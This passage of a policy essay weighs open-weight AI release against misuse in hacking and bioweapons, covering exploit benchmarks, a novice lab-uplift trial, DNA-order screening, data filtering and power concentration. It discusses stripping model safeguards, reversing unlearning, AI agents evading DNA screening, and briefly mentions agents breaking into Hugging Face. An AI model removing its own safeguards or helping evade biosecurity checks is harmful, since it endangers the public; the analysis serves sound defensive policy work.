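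*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also criticised the release. On August 17, he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

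The same article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because in July Kimi K3 had not run code of its choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3, but Japan's institute later saw GLM-5.3 do it on seven. Irregular's 3 out of 13 is now better evidence that the alarm may exceed the threat.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further. It wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but the model also got better at exploiting them, apparently more than the company intended. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough computing power and skilled staff could in principle have done similar training without announcing it or waiting two weeks. Tests of GLM-5.2 as published gave little indication of what further training could produce.

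### Which costs fall and which remain

Skill and labour now cost attackers much less, at least those who already know what they are doing. The tools around a model matter too. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 hacking problems, and Graphistry's own software running Claude Opus solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Such software takes effort to build, but a criminal group needs to build it only once and can sell it to others.

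An open model also lets the attacker avoid a supplier who might be watching, but this costs more than using the supplier's service. The $20.40 in Anthropic's experiment is what Z.ai charges on its own service, where it can see what customers do. Tom's Hardware objects that running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That is a serious obstacle to buying a suitable machine, but less of an obstacle to renting one. If the machine rents for $15,000 a month, as in the earlier example, eight hours cost about $167. That is about eight times the Z.ai price, but still very little for a working exploit. However, the company that rents out the machine can keep a record of who paid for it.

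Attackers still have to get into a network, collect the money and avoid arrest. Saxe describes an underground economy of access brokers, payment channels and marketplaces that supports this work. He thinks that no single task holds back most of this economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

A hypothetical gang shows how the falling and the remaining costs work together. It pays a broker 500 dollars for access to a company's network and a specialist 2,000 dollars for 20 hours of work there. One attack in ten ends in a ransom, and the gang keeps 70% of it after paying people to launder the money. On average, an attack brings in 7% of the ransom, so the gang breaks even at

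ransom = 2,500 / 0.07 ≈ 35,700 dollars

If a model reduces the cost of labour to 200 dollars, the break-even ransom drops to 10,000 dollars. The gang can then profit from attacking a dentist who could pay 20,000 dollars, which was not worthwhile before. Cheaper labour thus makes smaller and poorer victims profitable to attack, even if no attack becomes more sophisticated.

But even if the model's work were free, the gang would still need a ransom of about 7,100 dollars to cover the cost of access. And if banks and police make laundering so difficult that the gang keeps only 35%, the break-even ransom returns to 20,000 dollars. Governments can raise these costs whatever happens to the weights, but they have to keep repeating the work. Tom Uren's column in Lawfare, which reports that an international police operation had disrupted a criminal network called SocGholish, compares such takedowns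 to mowing the lawn.

### Misuse that nobody is in a position to see

Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked. Unlike the laboratory results, this is real criminal use. It fits the costs described above, since the victim pays for the computing power and no supplier monitors the model's use. But it doesn't show that the attackers needed the model, since they had already broken into a cloud account and may have used the model for something as ordinary as writing emails.

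Some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted attacks concern closed models. Saxe cites two by Anthropic, one about criminals who ran much of their hacking through an AI agent and one about a spying campaign. Anthropic could write them because people had misused its own service and left records. With an open model, investigators work from whatever they find on the victim's machines, and they usually can't tell from the finished code which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

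Counting published cases is therefore misleading. Suppose closed providers detect and report 30% of serious misuse, while investigators can link only 1% of attacks that used privately run open models to those models. If 12 published cases involve closed models and one involves an open model, the best guess is 40 real cases with closed models and 100 with open ones. The percentages are invented, and one case is far too few for a reliable estimate, but we clearly can't tell from a short list of cases how common such misuse is.

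The list could also be short because attackers make little use of these models. Stolen passwords and old flaws still work, so many criminals have little reason to change a profitable routine. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for only about two months when Irregular and Japan's institute published their results. To tell limited use from poor visibility, researchers need sources that don't depend on a provider's records. Police can look for models on the servers they seize, and cloud companies can report how often they find models on hijacked accounts. Researchers can also leave decoy systems online and watch for attacks that adapt faster than a person could.

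### Equipment that nobody updates

The earlier formula for slow updates assumed that every machine gets the repair in the end. If a share *a* never will, and half of the others that are still vulnerable get it every *h* months, the share still exposed after *t* months is

share exposed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *a* at 10% and *h* at one month, about 16% of machines are exposed after four months and 10% after a year, and the share then stays at 10%. Defenders can't reduce it with a better model, but attackers can use one to find more flaws in the same machines.

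Abandoned software has no one to repair it, and the same is often true of cheap connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, once the manufacturer loses interest or closes. Anthropic's researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of networked devices. A repair to a wireless driver may have to pass from the chip maker to the device maker and then to the owner. If each of the three does its part 70% of the time, about a third of the devices get the repair.

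Factories and power stations may be unable to install an available fix because doing so would mean stopping the equipment. According to Digital Today, no model the UK's AISI had tested by May 2026 had completed its simulated attack on an industrial control system. That is somewhat reassuring, but both closed and open models have improved since. Attackers also may not need to reach the control system, since a company that loses its office computers to ransomware may stop production itself.

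Hospitals and small firms can often get the repair, but they lack the staff to install it quickly or respond to an alarm at night. Their monitoring is close to that in the first row of the table, and the lower break-even ransom makes the small firms newly attractive to attackers.

A neglected website could also endanger its visitors. SocGholish used hacked WordPress websites, the kind many small businesses run, to spread malware disguised as updates, so people could infect their computers while trying to keep them safe. An owner may have little reason to pay for security that mostly protects strangers, which is the usual argument for making manufacturers responsible for updates over a device's whole life.

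### When defence would keep up

Faster updates alone won't be enough. GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to turn public information into an exploit. If half of the computers still without an update get it every two weeks, fewer than 2% have it after eight hours. Even if half get it every day, only about 21% do. The eight-hour figure comes from one experiment with an expert in charge, and an attacker still has to reach a victim with the exploit. But it suggests that defenders can't count on updating most computers before attackers can exploit a newly public flaw.

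Defenders could still keep up with attackers if three conditions held. Software companies would have to find most flaws before they publish their code, so that defenders less often have to rush to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. Organisations that can't update quickly would need someone to monitor their systems and respond to attacks, perhaps through a service that several small hospitals pay for together. And owners would have to replace machines that no longer get updates, or take them off the internet. Companies like Mozilla could readily meet the first condition. The third looks the least likely, because the owner of a ten-year-old camera that still works has no reason to think about it.

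The most direct way to check whether this is happening is to measure how soon after a fix is published attackers first target people who haven't installed it, and compare that with how long most users take to install it. Insurance records could show whether the typical ransomware victim is getting smaller, as the break-even calculation predicts. Irregular or the UK's AISI could repeat their network tests with defenders who try to stop the attacks, which would replace the invented alarm rates above with measured ones.

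Japan's institute has proposed that companies use test results like its own to decide which flaws to fix first, alongside existing aids such as the list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It warns against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, and it has not yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

The same combination of data could reveal misuse that nobody observes directly. As new flaws are disclosed, researchers could record which ones an open model can exploit in the laboratory, then track which ones attackers use. If attackers start using the first group sooner than similar flaws the model failed to exploit, open models are probably helping them. If the two groups show no difference after a year or two, a lack of exploits probably wasn't what limited attackers.

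## Biological weapons: barriers outside the model and knowledge left out of it

Most defences against hacking end in a repair that millions of computers can install, but the human body has no equivalent. The closest thing is a vaccine, which scientists have to develop and test, factories have to produce, and health workers have to give to one person at a time. In the Covid-19 pandemic, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had passed a large trial, and no earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast.

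A contagious disease also spreads without further effort from the attacker. If an outbreak starts with ten people and doubles every week, it reaches about 2,600 people after eight weeks and 655,000 after sixteen. Computer worms spread by themselves too, but their victims can disconnect a machine and restore it from a backup. A single biological attack could therefore be the kind of event the no-catastrophe standard is meant to prevent.

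Attacks with biological weapons have been extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that few people want to kill on a large scale, and that those who do seldom have the expertise and resources to do it with a disease. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing expertise. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on their new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). Those protections include real-time monitoring, which developers cannot do for a downloaded model.

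Knowledge is only one of the barriers to a biological attack, and the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of getting past each one. Suppose a determined amateur has a 10% chance of getting past each of four barriers, which are knowledge, materials, laboratory work and release. The overall chance is then 1 in 10,000. If a model removes the knowledge barrier and raises the chance in the laboratory to 30%, the overall chance rises to 30 in 10,000. If suppliers then refuse nine out of ten dangerous orders, it falls to 3 in 10,000. These figures are invented to illustrate how a strong barrier outside the model can make up for much of what a model adds.

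### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to complete a task. The best evidence on uplift in a real biology laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial is relevant to open-weight models because the second group had roughly the help that an equally capable open-weight model would give with its safeguards removed.

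For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The organisers gave safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

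| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the organisers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted, and the number of people who succeeded differed by only one between them. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, where 68.8% of their users succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly every session.

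Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered a novice's chances by a quarter or more than doubled them, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. For the core tasks, the estimate in the same analysis was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the figure of about 2.9 obtained by multiplying 1.42 across three tasks (1.42³).

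The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the models had no effect. If they had doubled the odds of finishing, the expected number of finishers in their group would have been nine or ten, instead of the four observed. With so few finishers, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would require more than 300 people in each group.

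The people with models did get further. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of them succeeded than of the people without models. An attacker could keep trying after the trial's eight weeks, and someone who gets further in that time might finish in sixteen. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work. A real novice would first have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention.

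### Why the result may not hold for newer models

How long the trial stays reassuring depends on what held the novices back. One obstacle was a lack of practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any language model, probably because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later read the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises their conclusion that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. A better model won't improve anyone's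 manual skill, but it will probably make fewer mistakes, so part of the barrier in 2025 was temporary.

Models have since improved on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work. Experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields. The best model when the test was introduced scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, while novices who used models scored 28%.

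These scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it did not enable them to complete the core tasks. The best models' scores are also getting closer together. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam came first in a newer 100-question test about work with human pathogens, but the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other.

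The novices' low score with models suggests that they often failed to use the models well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found the same when it tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but the models often did better on their own. If the novice is the weak point, a system that needs less from the novice could help more than the trial measured. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks with software tools, and the best of them matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Few amateurs have such a robot, and one success with a routine job doesn't show that a robot could replace a trained scientist in a long project.

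A trial with novices is also weak evidence about people who have some training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A graduate student with a grievance would therefore be more worrying than most of the participants, and may gain more from the same model.

Open models are now more capable than those the trial tested. The newest models available to its participants came out in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 matched the overall performance of a closed model released four months later. On a set of difficult science questions that includes biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, and differences in refusals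 hardly matter once a model's safeguards have been removed. OpenAI's gpt-oss study remains the most thorough public test of what an open model can do in biology after hostile training, but it dates from 2025 and no novice used the model in a laboratory.

Open models arguably still add little biological risk. Nearly 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so closed models were not much of an obstacle either. But providers of closed models can tighten their safeguards, and several have.

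Even a large uplift need not raise risk by the same factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The rise in risk is presumably smaller than the uplift because motive and the other barriers would remain. It would still be very serious, since doubling a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic adds more expected deaths than most other misuse of AI could.

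No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the models of 2026. The most useful trial would give both novices and people with some training an open model with its safeguards removed, along with software tools. The need for practical skill is probably still a barrier, but nobody has measured how large a barrier it is since August 2025.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person with the necessary skill still needs materials, some of which come from a small industry. Biologists routinely order DNA made to a specified sequence from specialized companies. This makes the order a chokepoint, regardless of which model the customer used or whether it had safeguards.

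Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes how suppliers screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers voluntarily follow a common procedure, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from those that don't.

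The nucleic acid synthesis industry began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2024, the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from synthesis suppliers that followed its screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). That arrangement relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

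On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, sets out the terms. Researchers with federal funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that such software has not authorised. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

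The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Biologists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) pointed to further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out machines already in laboratories and does nothing about ways of altering DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for it.

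Partial coverage protects less than it seems to. Suppose 18 of 20 suppliers screen perfectly. An order sent to a random supplier has a 90% chance of being screened, but an attacker who knows which two don't screen can order from one of them. An attacker who doesn't know can try one supplier after another, and will eventually succeed if a refusal has no further consequences. If the first refusal leads to a report and the police respond in time, this second attacker's chance of success falls to 10%. The new duty to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the screening, at least until the law covers every supplier.

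AI could also weaken the checks. Comparing sequences with a list works when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one, but Gammack warns that a model may be able to redesign such a sequence to look different while preserving what it does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert in a test of evading screening. NIST plans to test the screening software by attacking it, and NTI wants those tests to include AI-designed sequences. Open models also help the software's developers, who can use them to look for weaknesses. The developers then have to fix each weakness before someone else exploits it, as in computer security, but far fewer companies have to install the fix.

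In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening would require little of the AI companies, because another industry would do most of the work, but the manufacturers were asking for a burden on themselves. Two bills in Congress would establish mandatory rules. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also raise standards abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Suppliers that don't want American customers would be unaffected.

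### Slowing an outbreak that has begun

If an attacker gets past every barrier, the outcome depends on how fast the disease spreads and how soon anyone notices. Defences at this stage work the same way whether the outbreak comes from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature, and they don't require anyone to know what the attacker did with a model.

If an outbreak doubles every week, detecting it four weeks earlier means responding to one sixteenth as many cases. Health agencies can look for unusual genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, which may reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise a pattern among their patients. Early detection only helps if somebody acts on it, and an agency that has never planned for an unknown disease could easily lose those four weeks deciding how to respond.

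Protective equipment and clean air reduce the number of people each patient infects. Masks and respirators protect the wearer and keep hospitals and power stations running, if people stockpiled enough beforehand. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can remove or disable airborne pathogens in a room, even when nobody there knows an outbreak has begun.

Suppose ten people are ill, each patient infects two others, and masks and cleaner air each cut transmission by 30%. The table shows how many people become infected in the tenth round.

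| Measures | People infected by each patient | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10,240 |
| Masks | 1.4 | about 290 |
| Masks and cleaner air | 0.98 | about 8 |

The outbreak shrinks only when both measures are used, because together they bring the average number of people each case infects below one. The 30% figures are hypothetical. Both measures would do less against a disease that does not spread through the air, and cleaner air mainly protects people indoors.

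A faster vaccine is also more valuable when other measures have slowed the spread. With masks alone and one round of infection per week, about 32,000 people are infected in week 24. By week 48, the formula gives about 100 million a week. Real growth would level off before that as people became immune or stayed at home, but a vaccine after six months would still prevent far more infections than one after eleven. AI may shorten vaccine design, but it can do less to shorten the weeks a trial needs to show whether vaccinated people stay healthy, or the time needed to fill and deliver doses.

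Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in November 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to research diseases, medicines and vaccines, and will try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A country needs more than laboratory research, though, and Gronvall also wants more money for hospital preparedness.

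RAND describes four layers of defence against someone who uses AI to develop a weapon: restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Publishing a model's weights removes the first layer for that model and much of the third, so defence depends more on screening and on deterrence and response. A government that tolerates open models with strong biology capabilities should therefore fund defences outside the models before they arrive. Installing better air systems in public buildings, for example, takes years, while open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

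### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it, by removing dangerous material from the training data. Someone who removes that model's safeguards then gets less dangerous knowledge from it.

*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts related to biological risk, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data scored little better than chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and kept their general abilities. Filtering increased the computation used in training by less than 1%.

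The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. After 300 million tokens of such documents, the models still did well below the unfiltered ones. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly the length of 2,000 long books. An attacker would have to collect that much specialised text and pay for the training, and would still end up with a model less capable in the subject than an unfiltered one.

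The explainer's account of general ability is encouraging but omits a drawback of filtering. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, acknowledge that the filter also removed many harmless documents. That might matter to a biology student, whose subject overlaps with the targeted material, though it hardly matters to a customer who wants help with a tax return. The models were also small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters. Larger models may learn more from the few texts that a filter misses, and nobody knows whether they need stricter filtering. Some models can also infer facts that no single document in their training data states.

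How well filtering works depends on how the developer does it. Wallace and colleagues found that a version of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, while filtering out a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness does not. A developer that says it has filtered its data has therefore shown little until someone tests the model. Published descriptions of models often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to learn from failures.

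The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a document that the user provided or a search tool retrieved. Filtering therefore helps less against experts, who know which documents they need, than against novices who don't know what to look for. But a model that can search the web by itself may find some of those documents for a novice.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because most customers never need advanced virology. Programming is among the main things they pay for, and writing reliable code requires knowledge of how code fails. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit harmful skills so closely tied to useful ones. Developers could therefore make an open model much safer in biology while leaving it almost as useful to hackers.

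A developer also can't filter a model that is already public. Existing copies of GLM-5.2 and its rivals will keep whatever biology they learned. If that knowledge is already enough for a serious attack, filtering later models won't prevent that attack. If it isn't enough, filtering can keep later open models from supplying the rest, but only if every developer near the frontier does it. It helps that filtering takes little compute, so a developer that filters gives up little speed or money to a rival that doesn't.

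### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, ideally in a way that is hard to undo. The results have been poor. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed such techniques by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. That is a tiny fraction of the material that failed to restore the filtered models, which suggests that unlearning mostly makes knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. Methods that suppress particular concepts inside a model have a similar weakness.

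*Deep Ignorance* also tested filtering together with circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Combining the two worked better than using one, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Testing only one of these attacks can therefore make a protection look stronger than it is.

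In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant training as an unsolved problem, and Bengio and colleagues call the protections for open models immature. Even a method that only delays retraining has some value in biology, where an attacker may be one person with a small budget. The protection ends once someone else publishes a retrained copy, as it does with refusals. But making that copy would require deliberately collecting dangerous material, and fewer hobbyists may want to do that than to remove refusals.

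Another approach shapes a model's behaviour during its early training. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which adding texts about well-behaved AI reduced bad behaviour from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. This may make open models less likely to cause harm on their own, but it doesn't remove knowledge that someone could misuse.

### Design models and vaccine research

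The models discussed so far learned mainly from text, but specialised biological design models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in August that such models had helped design complete working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Such viruses could help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

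Design models are often much smaller than leading language models, so the cost of running them excludes fewer people. Refusals are also less useful for a model that handles sequences and doesn't hold a conversation. But someone still has to judge the model's proposed designs, obtain the DNA and test the result. For now, design models probably help experts more than amateurs. They may also produce sequences unlike anything on a supplier's screening list, so the case for screening orders by function gets stronger as the models improve.

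The same capabilities help people who work on vaccines and detection. A laboratory can adapt an open model to its own data, with the same privacy and independence as a security team that runs its own model. These benefits would matter a great deal in an outbreak, when scientists in the affected region have the first samples and little time to apply for access.

Some beneficial uses don't require anyone to publish weights. A Wired report listed by Homeland Security Newswire describes a model from the start-up Radical Numerics that the company says can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A clinic could use such a model on a sealed device that the company controls. Google DeepMind plans to give the UK's new lab trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models. Vetting should also be easier in biology than in computer security, because many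 laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already need official permission, and their staff work for institutions that a vetter can contact.

Filtering removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need as well as knowledge that an attacker wants. A developer could publish a filtered model for everyone and offer the unfiltered version to vetted laboratories. Most users would lose almost nothing. The most affected would be researchers who have a good reason to study pathogens but don't belong to an institution that a foreign company recognises. Public health agencies or the World Health Organization could vouch for them, ideally before an outbreak begins.

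## Dispersed power, independent research and the loss of a way to stop

Some supporters of open release would accept more misuse in return for protection against other dangers. They worry that a few companies or governments will have advanced AI to themselves, that outsiders won't be able to check it for faults, and that users will depend on suppliers who can cut them off. Opponents reply that nobody can stop a model once anyone can copy it.

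Suppose releasing an open model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and that without the release there is a 1 in 100 yearly chance that somebody uses AI to seize lasting power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the release has to cut the chance of a seizure by a tenth to offset the added risk of an attack. The first strong open model might do that, but the twelfth of similar quality probably wouldn't, because people who want an independent model already have one. Supporters of a release often argue that it adds little risk because attackers have substitutes, but those substitutes also reduce how much protection the release adds.

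### Sole control of advanced AI

The argument about power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it large economic, political and military advantages.
2. If only a few companies or states control it, they could use those advantages to dominate everyone else.
3. Published weights give many people a capable AI that nobody can take away from them.
4. Open release therefore makes domination less likely, which is worth some added misuse.

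Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. She does not treat publication as the only remedy, since she also led the 2023 paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which looked for other ways to achieve what people want from openness. The Cato Institute is more worried about governments, and argues that open models can prevent a top-down system in which the state could interfere with people's access to information.

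Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was wary of any plan that would leave one group in control of the most powerful AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. This programme favours an open model if it helps defenders more than attackers. If a model would make pandemics easier to start, the programme is a reason to fund air filters before the model is released.

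Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk method, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think attempts to keep AI in a few hands would require increasingly intrusive rules and create single points of failure. They would rather spread defences across many organisations so that no single failure is a disaster.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Being able to download a model does not automatically give people a check on whoever owns a better one. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that he estimates the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he argues freezing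 this gap would make it hard to compete. If a six-month gap is a serious handicap for a well-funded institute, people who use its models are hardly on equal terms with the leading company.

How much the gap matters depends on the kind of power. A six-month-old open model can be good enough to limit prices. Several hosting companies can offer the same open model, and competition among them pushes its price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. If such a model can do 80 of a customer's 100 tasks, the leader can charge a high premium only for the other 20. An older open model also gives users some protection against a company that quietly builds its own opinions into its model's answers, because they can compare the two models and change the open one.

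Six months could decide the outcome of a war or a race to automate research. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast AI changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take years to make use of a new capability, and if so, a leader gains little from a few months' advantage. If AI systems start to build much better successors, the advantage could grow quickly. The blog post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) defends open weights by arguing that open models are too weak for such self-improvement and that laboratories outside the frontier lack the computing power for it. If that is right, open models also can't do much to restrain a company that achieves it.

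Computing power also limits the check. Most people who use a large open model rent the machines, often from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A government that wants to silence an opposition newspaper can order the hosting company to close its account. The newspaper can then take the same model to a host in another country. This is an advantage over a closed model with one supplier, but a leader with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a better model than a newspaper that rents eight chips.

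Open weights seem to be a useful check on prices, censorship and petty abuses of a supplier's position, but they are a weak check on a state or company whose lead over everyone else is growing, which is the danger that would justify accepting a large risk of misuse.

### What researchers learned from weights

A second argument is that publishing weights prevents some harm as well as causing some. It assumes that outsiders can find some faults only by examining a model's weights, that closed developers won't give enough outsiders that access, and that finding these faults helps make later models safer. Casper, who works on safeguards, says it is hard to overstate how beneficial this research is.

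The best-known finding is that trained refusals are only a thin layer over abilities the model keeps. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open-weight models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers understand this only because they could study open weights directly. The finding matters for closed models too, since their developers also rely on refusals. But researchers did not need the most advanced models to make it. In 2023 and 2024 they used models such as Llama 2, which were well behind the best closed models of the time.

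Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by retraining it on ordinary, harmless data. They showed this with Llama 2, whose weights are published, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, which customers could retrain through OpenAI's service without access to the weights.

A third result is harder to get from old models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and a copy without them, widens as models get larger. Researchers could establish the trend with a family of existing open models, but learning whether it continues requires testing a larger one. This test requires access to the weights, but vetted researchers could run it on the developer's machines without the weights being made public.

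Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers full access to a model's inner workings before publication, and compares the arrangement to crash tests for cars. But a developer that chooses the researchers can leave out its critics or end a project that is going badly for the company. A government institute or a group of universities could choose them instead. This would still exclude unknown students, one of whom may have the best idea, but a student could try an idea on existing open models and apply for access if it works.

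The case for independent research therefore supports keeping a good range of open models available, and gives developers of closed models a strong reason to grant outside researchers access. It adds fairly little to the case for publishing the weights of the most capable model.

### Suppliers that stop and flaws that spread

Supporters argue that open weights make society more robust because organisations increasingly depend on AI for essential work. A closed supplier can go out of business, refuse a task or obey an order to stop, while a user with a private copy of the model can carry on. Supporters fear disruptions like the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the refusals during Hugging Face's investigation.

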